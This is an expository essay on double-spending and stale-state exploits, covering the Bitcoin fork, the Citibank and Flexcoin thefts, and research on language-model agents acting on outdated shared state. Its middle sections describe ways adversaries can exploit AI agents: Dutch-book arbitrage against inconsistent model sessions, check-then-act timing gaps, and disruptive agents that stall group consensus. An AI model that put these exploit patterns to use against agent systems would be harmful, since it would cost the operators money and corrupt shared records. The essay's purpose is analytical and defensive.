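Bitcoin's blockchain split into two branches on March 11, 2013. Version 0.8 of its software had replaced a database that could lock only a limited number of entries for changes at one time, and nobody had realized that this limit affected which blocks a node would accept. When a miner produced a block that needed more locks than the old database allowed, nodes running version 0.8 accepted it, many older nodes rejected it, and each group began adding to its own branch. *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013) explains that about 60 percent of the computing power was on the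 new version, so the old branch could not catch up without help.

During the split, a user paid about $10,000 to the payment company OKPay. The payment entered the new branch, but a conflicting transaction entered the old one, which the network eventually kept. Both sides had received the two transactions in the same order. Andresen thinks the most likely explanation is that mining groups erased their lists of waiting transactions, including the OKPay payment, when they went back to the old software.

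Users noticed the problem when their software began to behave strangely. According to Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, enough evidence accumulated in about an hour, and the developers agreed on a remedy roughly 40 minutes later. They asked miners to return to the old version, although it had less computing power behind it. Nodes with the new software would switch to the old branch once it became longer, but nodes with the old software would never accept the new branch. One mining group controlled 20 to 30 percent of the computing power, and its operator gave the old branch a majority by switching to it.

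Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013) reported the next day that the split had lasted about six hours. Abandoning 24 blocks to repair it cost the miners who had built them $26,000 in rewards, more than the amount double-spent.

The user who double-spent the $10,000 wanted to prove a point and published the details. The developer Christian Decker then searched for other cases and found 430 transactions that only the losing branch had confirmed, according to messages quoted in *Some PR preparation* (Vessenes, 2013). In seven of these cases, the winning branch had confirmed a conflicting transaction. One was for 261 bitcoins, and the other six totaled about 3. Vessenes wrote that nobody would lose money if OKPay got its money back or froze the user's balance, which leaves open whether it did either.

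Later attackers could double spend without waiting for an accident. The Morning Paper's *Misbehavior in Bitcoin* (2015) describes a follow-up experiment by Karame and colleagues on a private network. The merchant used version 0.8.1 and the miners used 0.8.2. The merchant's software accepted a payment that the miners' software rejected, and the double spend succeeded every time.

In *Significant losses by double-spending unconfirmed transactions*, posted to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, simongreen (2015) reported using a similar gap in July 2015 to make numerous profitable double spends against real businesses. The first payment was of a kind that some businesses accepted but miners often ignored, so the attacker could wait until the business had delivered before sending the conflicting transaction, with no race between the two. simongreen said that one currency exchange, Shapeshift,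 lost about 3 bitcoins in a week. Someone on the list asked whether simongreen, who claimed to be issuing a warning, had returned the money.

These cases add the risk that a distributed agent's parts will disagree about a balance because they run different versions of the same rules, even when each part has all the information. This risk doesn't come from distance, and the disagreement lasts until somebody changes the rules.

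### One bank with many terminals

Bitcoin is an imperfect model of an agent because its nodes have different owners. If a shop accepts a payment and miners confirm a conflicting transaction instead, the shop bears the whole loss and the miners lose nothing. A bank with many terminals is much closer to the example of two offices sharing one purse, because the bank bears the losses from all its terminals.

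Between June 2009 and January 2010, a group of thieves took more than $1 million from Citibank at about a dozen casinos in California and Nevada. They opened Citibank checking accounts and deposited money, typically between $9,000 and $10,000, then made several identical withdrawals at the casinos' cash advance kiosks. The withdrawals had to take place within 60 seconds of one another, and the kiosks paid out several times what was in the account. Prosecutors charged 14 people (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, *14 Charged in Million Dollar “Gone in 60 Seconds” Bank Fraud*, 2012).

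A later announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California, *Ringleader Pleads Guilty To Million Dollar Bank Fraud*, adds that the group overdrew more than 20 accounts by tens of thousands of dollars each. They withdrew 10 times the deposit from one account, as if 10 offices had each paid out the full amount.

The case fits the conditions for a double claim well. One bank bore all the losses. Its system processed each withdrawal without accounting for the others, and the thieves acted before the bank's records were updated. The bank's preferences don't explain the losses, since it did not want to pay anyone 10 times their balance and would have refused if the withdrawals had come a few minutes apart. The thieves needed to know how the bank's system behaved, but they didn't need any news that the bank lacked.

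The exact fault is less certain, because the prosecutors refer only to a gap in Citibank's security protocols. The system may have checked each withdrawal against a balance from which it had not yet deducted the others, which would be a case of stale state. Alternatively, it may have treated identical requests within a minute as accidental repeats of one message and deducted the money only once. The thieves' insistence on identical withdrawals may point to the second explanation. In that case, the bank would have counted several real withdrawals as one, which is the opposite of paying one claim twice.

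Almost none of the thieves' 60-second window was due to distance. Light could cross the United States in about 15 milliseconds, so the window would have been thousands of times shorter if the bank had handled each withdrawal as fast as physics allows.

The bank could also find out who its customers were, a defense that Bitcoin shops lacked. Karame and colleagues made thousands of double-spending attempts from the same Bitcoin addresses without penalty. The Citibank thieves had opened accounts, and an FBI-led investigation ended in arrests almost three years after the last theft. By the time the ringleader pleaded guilty in 2014, 12 others had done so and the remaining defendant was a fugitive. The courts ordered several defendants to repay sums between $65,260 and $307,161. The announcements don't cover how much of this money reached Citibank or how the bank first noticed the thefts.

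### Simultaneous requests to one database

An agent can lose money in this way even without distant parts. Flexcoin, an exchange that stored bitcoins for its customers, kept their balances in its own system. On March 2, 2014, an attacker sent the system thousands of simultaneous requests to move coins from one account to another. The system carried out many of them before it updated the balances, so the sending account paid out more than it held. The attacker repeated this through a series of accounts, each time with a larger sum, and then withdrew the coins.

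*ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) reports that the attacker took all the bitcoins stored in the Flexcoin exchange. The customers lost their money and Flexcoin had to close. This is the only case here in which double spending drained the victim completely.

Warszawski and Bailis illustrate the fault with a short withdrawal program that reads the balance, checks that it is large enough, and writes the new balance. Suppose an account holds $100 and two requests for $99 arrive together. Both read $100, pass the check, and write a new balance of $1. The customer has received $198, but the record shows a valid balance of $1.

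To find out how common such faults are, Warszawski and Bailis examined 12 widely used programs for running online shops, written in four programming languages. More than two million websites used these programs, over half of all online shops at the time. They recorded what each program did to its database during normal use, then used their own tool to search for combinations of requests that could interfere with each other. They tested the suspicious combinations by attacking their own copies of the programs.

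They found 22 faults that an attacker could exploit:

| What the fault allowed | Number found |
|---|---|
| Selling more stock than the shop had, or miscounting it | 9 |
| Spending a gift voucher more often than allowed | 8 |
| Adding goods to an order without paying for them | 5 |

In three of the programs, a customer could buy one gift card and spend it an unlimited number of times by placing several orders at once. The third kind of fault let a customer start paying for a pen, add a laptop while the payment was going through, and receive both for the price of the pen. Eleven of the 12 programs had at least one of these faults.

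Warszawski and Bailis found these faults in the software but didn't check whether anyone had used them to steal. Individual shops might have repaired their own copies, although the researchers think it unlikely that all two million did. Most of the attacks worked when the researchers sent requests quickly by hand. For eight of the 22, they added a delay of 200 milliseconds between the program and its database, which made the staleness window easier to hit.

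Such faults can survive for years because a typical shop receives only a few orders per minute and two of them rarely collide, but an attacker can cause a collision on purpose. The average error rate in ordinary business is therefore a poor guide to how much an adversary could take from a shop or a larger agent. These faults also remain hard to detect automatically. Chen, Kwon and Lee (2025) describe a newer detection tool in *RACEDB* and say that existing tools often fall short.

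Stricter database settings would have prevented only five of the 22 faults. Many databases can guarantee that groups of operations, called transactions, have the same result as if they had run one at a time, but the default settings are usually weaker. In the other 17 faults, the programmers had not put the check and the deduction in the same transaction, so even the strictest setting left a gap between them.

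The same gap can allow a double withdrawal even when operations are linearizable, meaning that each takes effect at a single instant. If reading a balance and writing a new one are separate operations, both requests can read $100 before either writes $1. To protect its money, an agent has to make the whole withdrawal, including the balance check, one operation. The owners of a shared account that works this way must reach consensus, unless they have divided the money between them in advance.

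## Experiments with AI models and teams of AI agents

A shop's database may leave a gap of milliseconds between checking a balance and deducting a payment. An AI agent's gap can last seconds or minutes, because a language model must generate text between reading a fact and acting on it. Copies of one model can also contradict each other even when no fact has changed, because each received a different question.

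Researchers have tested both problems. Some calculated what an adversary could have won, others changed a fact themselves and watched how an agent reacted, and one group added agents whose job was to disrupt the rest. Nobody took any money in these experiments, so they show openings for theft rather than actual thefts like the Citibank and Flexcoin cases.

### Dutch books against separate sessions

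Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the stock market and calculated how much a bookmaker could be sure of winning from their answers. They used two stocks on each of 50 trading days in late 2025, for a total of 100 cases. For each case, they gave a model the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and asked it for the chance that the next day's scaled return, *z*, would fall in a certain range. Four bins with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 can be combined into 14 such ranges. They asked each question in a new session with no access to the other questions or answers. Including later variations, the models answered 365,100 questions.

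Suppose a model gives event *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, and treat this as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The bookmaker buys *b*ᵢ of these tickets, or sells them if *b*ᵢ is negative. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bookmaker wants the worst possible result to be as good as it can be:

max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

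The limit on the total stake stops the bookmaker from making the profit arbitrarily large by placing bigger bets. Linear programming, a standard method, solves such problems exactly. The answer is zero if the probabilities are coherent and positive if they aren't.

In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that *z* would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two numbers should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334. The bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one:

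| | *z* from −1 to 0 | *z* from 0 to 1 | Any other *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for two tickets | −0.2611 | −0.2611 | −0.2611 |
| Received for one ticket | +0.2722 | +0.2722 | +0.2722 |
| Payout on tickets bought | +0.3333 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Payout on ticket sold | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Bookmaker's profit | +0.0111 | +0.0111 | +0.0111 |

The same number measures how far the model is from coherence. Moving each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 in the right direction would make them add up, and no smaller adjustment would. The model could also nearly eliminate this bookmaker's profit by using that number as a margin, buying each $1 ticket for 1.1 cents less than its stated probability and selling for 1.1 cents more.

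The average sure profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in between. Accuracy varied much less than coherence, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that Daniel Paleka and colleagues found the same link in 2025 when they tested forecasts for selected kinds of consistency. Paleka and colleagues also showed that correcting inconsistent forecasts can improve them on average, whatever the outcome. But coherence alone doesn't make a forecast good, since a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150 percent would be perfectly coherent.

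Andrews and Sarkar then varied their questions to GPT-OSS-120B and found that irrelevant remarks from the person asking could raise the sure profit about tenfold. The most damaging remarks were an admittedly uninformed guess that the probability was around 70 percent and a comment that the person felt optimistic. Mentioning that morning's coffee also made a significant difference.

Averaging up to five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95 percent of the answers were the same all five times. So most of the contradictions were not the random slips that Miller's extra redundancy would catch. Asking all 14 questions in one session removed nearly all of the sure profit.

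Unlike the East and West offices, where West lacked a fact that East had, these sessions all had the same returns and the same training. Pooling their facts or giving them a faster line would change nothing. But no session knew the other questions. Each gave only one number, which can't be incoherent by itself, so the incoherence exists only between sessions.

The bookmaker also needs only a list of the answers, not news about the stock. If the sessions belonged to one agent and shared its money, this would be much closer to a classical Dutch book than the outsider's trade with West. The profits are hypothetical, though, because nobody could trade with the models, and stating a probability is different from offering to bet at it, as the hat players showed.

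Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, traces part of the problem to how models learn. Suppose half of the training text comes from writers who assert a claim and half from writers who deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability when a question resembles the first group's writing. It might price a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true at 60 cents when asked in one style and 40 cents when asked in the other. A bookmaker who buys at 40 and sells at 60 keeps 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible.

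Dragonevskiy agrees that style is evidence about who wrote a text, which could be a reason for the model to take it into account. But Dragonevskiy points out that people can word a question however they like, so the wording is not evidence about the answer.

Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and calculated that rewording or negating a claim allowed a sure profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training a model against a simulated bookmaker cut the profit from negated claims about a hundredfold, but in half of these runs the model ended up giving uninformative answers. Dragonevskiy fixed this by also training the model to match its probabilities to how often claims are true. In the 7-billion-parameter model, some of the improvement came from near-total confidence on most questions, which is coherent but not necessarily justified.

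### Facts that change while an agent is generating

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) divides an agent's action into three steps: reading shared facts, generating text, and writing the result to the shared record. The action is stale if another agent changes one of those facts between the first step and the last. For example, an agent that books flights reads a trip date of June 14. While it drafts the reservation, the user moves the trip to June 21 through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for June 14, although nothing in the system has malfunctioned.

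Khan ran 100 sessions of each of three workloads with GPT-4o:

| Workload | Order of work | Sessions with a stale action |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and review | Both agents read the document before either writes | 100% |
| Triage | Three agents work in a chain, and their reads sometimes overlap | 35% |
| Planning and execution | One agent finishes before the next begins | 1% |

Khan designed the first workload so that staleness was certain and the last so that it was nearly impossible. The rates therefore show that the detection software can tell the workloads apart, but they are little evidence of how common stale actions are in practice.

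A second test used six scenarios modeled on published examples for popular agent software. In five of them, the agents shared no changeable record, and none of the 500 sessions contained a stale action. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and 90 of 100 sessions contained a stale action. Khan also searched a public collection of 1,242 multi-agent runs. The software could read only 600 of them and found no stale actions, but few of those runs had agents sharing a changeable record in the way staleness requires. Stale actions seem to depend far more on how a team shares its records than on which model it uses.

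A stale fact does no harm if the agent would have acted the same way with the current one. Khan measured this by replacing the stale fact with the current one and comparing the agents' decisions. A reviewer changed its assessment in all 43 cases, and an engineer changed its solution in 18 of 33. An editor did not change its decision in any of 100 cases, because it wrote its own text regardless of what it had read. In all these cases, the agent had originally read an entry that was still empty. In a separate task, where an outdated value replaced a current one, the agent assigned a different priority in 150 of 200 cases. The outdated value mattered mainly when it and the current value fell on opposite sides of a threshold.

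### Lost updates

One of Khan's examples comes from a deployed application, ByteDance's deer-flow. In May 2026 someone reported that its to-do list appeared while an agent was working and vanished when the agent finished. A later step had written an empty value to the shared record, which by default kept only the latest write. Khan reproduced the fault, which erased two to-do items. A rule that merged the writes preserved both items but conflicted with another component that defined the same list differently.

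In deer-flow, a later step in the sequence erased the list, so the fault lay in the rule for combining writes. Faster messages wouldn't have helped, so the case isn't a clear example of delay, and nobody attacked the system.

Letta, which lets several agents share a block of memory, lost simultaneous writes. Khan asked four agents to read a shared plan at the same time and each add a step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error message. In a related test in *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to the same entry and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials. The same fault in a payment record would hide some of the payments. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) calls consistency the most pressing open challenge for the memory of teams of agents.

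Saving every write doesn't guarantee a coherent result. S-Bus is software that prevents lost contributions by rejecting a write if something the agent read has since changed. When several agents used it to write one text together, a language model judged that all of the texts contradicted themselves, compared with 86 percent when later writes erased earlier ones. When each agent had its own part to write, the results were coherent whether or not the agents had read stale facts. Giving each part one owner helped here, much as escrow does with money.

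A single agent's actions can also take effect out of order. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, runs all the tool calls in a model's reply at the same time. Khan gave models a five-step task with simulated tools and delays. The first step was to create a database and the last was to send it live traffic. GPT-4o mini issued the steps in the right order, but in 22 of 30 runs they took effect out of order, and live traffic could start before the database existed. The conversation record still listed the steps in the right order, so someone reading it would not have noticed the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided it by issuing one call at a time.

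### What prevention costs

Khan compared two ways of preventing stale actions in the original three workloads. Under locking, an agent reserves the facts it needs before it starts, and the system refuses other agents that request them. Under snapshot isolation, agents reserve nothing, and the system rejects an agent's write if anything that agent read has since changed.

Locking prevented every stale action. Snapshot isolation did too, except in 3 percent of triage sessions. In those sessions, an agent read an old version of a ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing to the shared record, so it never triggered the check that runs on writes. A stricter version that also checks agents that only read closes this gap.

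Snapshot isolation increased the amount of text the models processed by about 8 percent in one workload and made no clear difference in most other comparisons. Locking was expensive only in triage, where it cost 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In another test, Khan made up to 16 agents compete for the same entries. Under snapshot isolation, the agents repeated about one generation for each write the system rejected, so the extra text they processed rose in proportion to the rejection rate. If the system rejects a tenth of writes, the agents process about 11 percent more text. At 93 percent, the highest rate in the test, the amount about doubles.

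### Harmless and harmful changes

Making an agent start again after every change wastes work when the change is irrelevant. Zheng, Long and colleagues studied this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), using 16 computer administration tasks. In one task, an agent may put a copy of some data into use only if the copy has passed validation. While the agent prepares its request, somebody may update an audit field, which doesn't affect the request, or mark the validation as failed, which should stop it. Either change gives the record a new version number.

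Zheng and colleagues forced such changes to happen just before the write and compared different checks on a real database. The last two columns are shares of all attempts:

| Check before writing | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe actions | Safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
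| Does the action still meet its conditions? | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes, so the 45.5 percent doesn't measure how often staleness causes harm in ordinary use. The comparison between checks is more informative. Checking the conditions stopped all the unsafe actions without blocking any harmless ones.

That advantage depends on someone having listed all the conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that weren't on the list, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads it, and the condition check let all five through. Checking for a new version of the record caught three but missed the two that involved changes elsewhere in the database.

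Safety also depends on whether the agent or the software keeps track of the version number. When the agent had to supply it, 4.9 percent of the decisions in a replay of three small models' requests led to unsafe actions. Some of the models often gave the wrong number, which sometimes happened to match the record's new version. When the software stored the number, no decisions led to unsafe actions.

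After an unsafe action was blocked, agents tried it again 48 percent of the time if they learned only that the version had changed and received another possibly outdated copy. They tried it again less than 2 percent of the time if they learned which condition had failed and saw its current value.

These checks, like Khan's, read one current record when a write happens, so the measured overhead does not include the wait for messages between distant copies.

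### Old text in one agent's context

Even an agent that works alone keeps a second copy of the facts, because what it reads from a file stays in its context (the text the model works from) after the file changes. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested three models on 40 questions whose answers were in a set of files. They put a false statement in a file and restored the true one immediately after the agent read it. An answer counted as correct if it matched the restored file.

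| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false statement at any point | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No notice of the change | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Warning that the file changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must look at the change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Software corrects or removes the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The agents in the second row had no sign that anything had changed. Like West, they reasoned sensibly from an outdated fact. The third row is more worrying because those agents did receive a warning. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases when it reread a file after the warning, but in only 6 of the 22 when it did not.

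Correcting the old text worked every time and required less processing than giving the agent no notice. But Liu and colleagues tested only 40 questions, with changes their software could detect. Correcting the text also doesn't correct summaries or plans the agent has already based on it. An agent could therefore have the right price in its context and still follow a plan it made with the wrong one.

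### Checking first and acting later

To exploit an agent's staleness, an adversary would look for tasks in which the agent checks a fact and acts on it later. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 realistic tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. They judged by hand that 56 had a gap between the check and the action, during which a change could make the action wrong. They did not measure how often an adversary could cause such a change, or how much the adversary would gain from it.

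In the messaging tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o took an average of 1.7 seconds between the check and the action. This delay had almost nothing to do with distance. Lilienthal and Hong reduced it to 0.07 seconds by combining the two steps into one tool, so that the model no longer had to generate text in between. Putting the balance check and the deduction in one transaction was a similar remedy for the online shops' faults. Rewording the user's request to discourage such gaps reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.

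### Whether groups of models can agree

Parts of an agent that share an undivided budget need to agree on the order of their withdrawals. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by exchanging messages. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave its reasons and saw the other agents' proposals and reasons. The game stopped when two thirds of the agents voted to end it, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it. No agent had reason to prefer one number to another.

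Without a disruptive member, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of 16, at 46.6 percent compared with 33.3 percent. Telling Qwen3-14B that some members might be malicious lowered its success rate from 75.4 percent to 59.1 percent, even though every member was honest in both cases.

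This task is trivial for ordinary software, because the agents would agree immediately if each adopted the lowest number proposed in the first round. The failures therefore come from how these models negotiate. Both models are small and date from 2025, so stronger ones may do much better. An agent that needs its parts to agree on payments has little reason to let them negotiate in words when it could use a proven consensus method.

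Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four disruptive agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one disruptor sharply reduced the success rate, although it had to send every agent the same message and so couldn't use the conflicting messages that make the Byzantine generals' problem hard. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on an invalid result.

The disruptors had nothing to gain, since no number was worth more than another. With money at stake, stalling would be more dangerous when setting prices than when approving withdrawals, because a group that can't agree on a new price leaves its old offer open.

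## Applying the evidence to a very large mind

The AI agents in these experiments were slow mainly because they had to generate text, and better engineering could shorten most of that delay. A mind the size of a planet, which futurists call a Jupiter brain, would also have delays that no engineering can remove. Sandberg (1999) imagined daily life among Jupiter brains in *The physics of information processing superobjects*.

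### Delays across a planet

Sandberg's shorter essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* treats the mind as a ball of radius *R*. A signal at the speed of light needs at most 2*R*/*c* to cross it, and an average of 36*R*/35*c* to travel between two points picked at random. For balls the size of Earth and Jupiter, this gives:

| | Earth (*R* = 6,371 km) | Jupiter (*R* = 69,911 km) |
|---|---|---|
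| Longest delay, straight through | 42.5 ms | 466 ms |
| Average delay, straight through | 21.9 ms | 240 ms |
| Longest delay, around the surface | 66.8 ms | 733 ms |

According to the essay, the important quantity is the ratio of the signal delay *L* to the time *t* that a part needs for one processing step. In a human brain *L*/*t* is between 0.1 and 10, and in a microprocessor it is about 0.3. To keep the ratio near 1, a mind's radius must stay below *tc*/2, or *tc*/4 if its parts also need replies. A planet-sized mind could therefore keep its parts synchronized only if they took about 25 steps a second. If they took a step every nanosecond, as a computer chip does, one part of an Earth-sized mind would take 42 million steps before a signal about the first could reach the far side.

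### Whether it would still be one agent

Doubts that such a mind could stay unified go back to at least 1997, when Paul Hughes argued on a mailing list that two distant centers of one mind would diverge in will and outlook before they could communicate. Clemmensen (1997), in *Re: goo prophylaxis*, replied that a nerve pulse takes about as long to cross a brain as light takes to cross a star, and that a human mind may itself consist of many interacting parts. The timing comparison holds for a planet the size of Earth but not for the Sun. Light takes 4.6 seconds to cross the Sun, while Sandberg puts delays in the brain at 100 milliseconds or less.

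In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson objects that a mind can't "be of one mind" if much of it doesn't know the current situation. Henson expects fast thinkers to crowd together instead. People who thought a million times faster than we do would have to live within about 300 meters of each other to talk without an awkward pause. Henson sees an early sign of this in trading firms that move their computers closer to the exchange. A comment on the post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* also mentions electronic markets, where one machine's situation can change faster than news of it can reach another machine a few kilometers away.

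Sandberg is less pessimistic. A large mind could consist of smaller units that each stay synchronized internally and exchange messages on a slower timescale.

Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, turns the worry into a formula. Suppose a conscious moment lasts for a time *θ*, and all the places that contribute to it must exchange signals both ways within that time. If signals travel no faster than *v*, each exchange can span at most *vθ*/2. The diameter *D* of the mind then satisfies

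*D* ≤ *κvθ*

where *κ* is 1 if everything communicates through a central hub and 1/2 if every place must communicate directly with every other. With signals at the speed of light, an Earth-sized mind would need moments of 42.5 or 85 milliseconds. That is within the range of tens to hundreds of milliseconds that Bennett cites for human perception. A Jupiter-sized mind would need about half a second or a full second. Beyond the limit, Bennett says, you get "a bigger committee" instead of a bigger mind. The result depends on two assumptions, that unity requires an instant at which all the ingredients are present together and that they must exchange signals within the moment, and Bennett accepts that the limit fails if either is wrong.

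Whether an agent can be exploited doesn't depend on consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, imagine an orbiting computer in constant contact with 200 robots on a planet. Depending on how closely they are connected, the system might be one mind, 201 minds or something in between. Schwitzgebel and Nelson set aside any meaningful delay from the speed of light, but they ask who is making the promise when one robot promises something. If the promise commits the whole system, the robots in effect share an account that each of them can spend from, and a thief can exploit that as easily whether the system is one mind or many.

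Others have described agents in similar terms without discussing theft. *Against Time in Agent Models* argues that an agent spread out in space has no single timeline, only a partial order of events, and a comment below it suggests treating minds as systems that maintain invariants under eventual consistency. *Distributed Decisions* uses the example of a company whose cashiers and marketing staff each act on local information, most of which never reaches the others. The closest case with an attacker is *When Child Inherits* (2026), which demonstrates an attack on a team of AI agents whose main agent acts on an outdated view of a shared resource.

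Nobody seems to have argued in print that an adversary could drain a very large mind's resources by exploiting its internal delays. The argument for this is an inference from evidence about banks, exchanges and databases.

### What the speed of light allows an adversary

Suppose a price changes at East. The mind needs a time *T*ₘ to correct West's price, including the time East takes to send the news and West takes to act on it. The adversary needs *T*ₐ to learn the news at East and get an order to West. The adversary can snipe West only during

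*T*ₘ − *T*ₐ

Since *T*ₐ can't be less than *d*/*c*, the opening is never longer than *T*ₘ − *d*/*c*. As with the two offices, the opening disappears if the mind's links run at the speed of light and West reprices immediately, however large the mind is.

A solid mind may even be able to send signals across itself faster than an outsider can. *S-money* (Kent, 2018) considers parties on Earth who can't send fast signals through the planet, so their quickest route between two points is around the surface. An outsider dealing with a planet-sized mind might have the same problem, while the mind could signal straight through its interior. Between opposite sides, the mind's message would arrive 24 milliseconds before the outsider's if the mind were Earth-sized, and 266 milliseconds before if it were Jupiter-sized.

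The mind keeps that lead between opposite parts as long as its signals travel faster than 2/π, or 64 percent, of the speed of light. Signals in glass fiber travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which is just fast enough for parts that are almost exactly opposite each other. For parts closer together, the route around the surface is not enough longer than the direct route to make up for the fiber's slower signals. A mind with fiber links would therefore lose most of these races to an outsider whose signals travel at the speed of light.

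Bad organization can open a much wider gap than slow links. Suppose only East may set prices, and news arrives from outside on West's side of the mind. The news takes *d*/*c* to reach East, and the new price takes another *d*/*c* to get back to West. An adversary at West therefore has up to 85 milliseconds to trade at the old price if the mind is Earth-sized, and 933 milliseconds if it is Jupiter-sized. This resembles the dark pools that copied their prices from a slower official feed. West could close the gap by acting on the news directly, but then the mind would have two offices setting prices.

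Double spending needs no fast link, since the confederates only have to present their claims less than *d*/*c* apart. If they are on opposite sides of an Earth-sized mind, their clocks must agree to within 42.5 milliseconds. Two people with good watches could probably coordinate well enough to double-spend against a Jupiter-sized mind. Presenting claims to many parts at once is harder. If 1,000 parts fill an Earth-sized ball evenly, neighbors are about 1,000 km apart, so the confederates' clocks must agree to within about 3 milliseconds. They would have much longer if the mind had parts on both Earth and Mars, because light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between the planets, according to Dartmouth's *Coordinating Computers In a Relativistic Universe* (2025).

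Under relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which claim came first if neither could have influenced the other. The mind therefore can't tell the original claim from the copy by the order of events alone, and needs a rule for choosing. The known methods of coordination still work. The Dartmouth article reports a proof by the computer scientist Siddhartha Jayanti that if a distributed algorithm is correct in the classical setting, every observer in a relativistic setting will agree that it is correct, even if they disagree about why.

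### How much the adversary could take

If *n* parts can each commit the whole purse *W* before hearing from the others, the overdraft in each window is at most

(*n* − 1)*W*

The thieves who withdrew 10 times their deposit from Citibank came out 9 deposits ahead, as this formula gives for *n* = 10.

The bound falls quickly if parts consult even a few others. Bezerra and Kuznetsov (2022), in *How to Tame Multiple Spending in Decentralized Cryptocurrencies*, study payment systems in which a participant accepts a payment only after hearing from a group of *q* participants, called a quorum. If *f* of the *n* participants are faulty, a cheat can spend the same asset at most

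(*n* − *f*)/(*q* − *f*)

times, rounded down. As with the sealers, no honest participant will approve two conflicting payments, so the cheat needs a separate set of honest members for each one. With *q* = 1 and no faulty members, the formula gives *n*.

Suppose an Earth-sized mind has 1,000 honest parts, spread evenly, and a purse of $1 million. A part at the center asks its nearest neighbors before it pays:

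| Quorum, including the part itself | Wait for replies | Times the purse can be spent | Largest overdraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 1,000 | $999 million |
| 10 | 9 ms | 100 | $99 million |
| 100 | 20 ms | 10 | $9 million |
| 501 | 34 ms | 1 | 0 |

Parts near the surface would wait a third to a half longer. Faulty parts weaken the protection. If an adversary had subverted 50 of the 1,000 parts, quorums of 100 would allow 19 payments instead of 10. Two honest requests can also block each other if each gets some of the approvals the other needs.

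These figures apply most directly to promises. A part can hand over only the fuel or machinery it has, but it can promise any amount. A second attack would also have to wait until the purse was refilled, and by then the mind would know about the first and could have changed its rules.

The loss from sniping builds up more gradually. The average loss per hour is

price changes per hour × chance of losing the race × average gap beyond the margin × units traded

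Only price changes larger than the margin count. For the earlier market maker with four equally fast rivals, the expected loss is 10 price changes an hour × a 0.8 chance of losing the race × 10 cents a share × 1 share = 80 cents an hour. A mind with 1,000 parts that each offered five units at the same stale price would lose up to $4,000 an hour. Setting the chance of losing the race to 1 gives the upper limit on the loss. The chance is zero if the adversary can't reach any part before the mind's own messages do.

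The formula assumes that West learns the new price before it changes again. In a market that moved 10 times a second, the far side of a Jupiter-sized mind would usually be four or five changes behind. If the price moves randomly, the typical error in a stale price grows with the square root of the delay. A Jupiter-sized mind has 11 times the delay of an Earth-sized one, so its typical error would be about 3.3 times as large.

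### What protection would cost

| Protection | Stale prices | Double claims | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | A short wait is enough | Needs an exchange of messages | Speed |
| Wider margins | Cover the average loss | Little help | Customers |
| Escrow | Can cap the loss | Prevents them | Refusals and idle money |
| Central approval of large commitments | Can cap the loss | Caps the loss | Slow large deals, one place to attack |
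| Reversal or punishment | Rarely available | Deters some thieves | Losses the mind can't recover |

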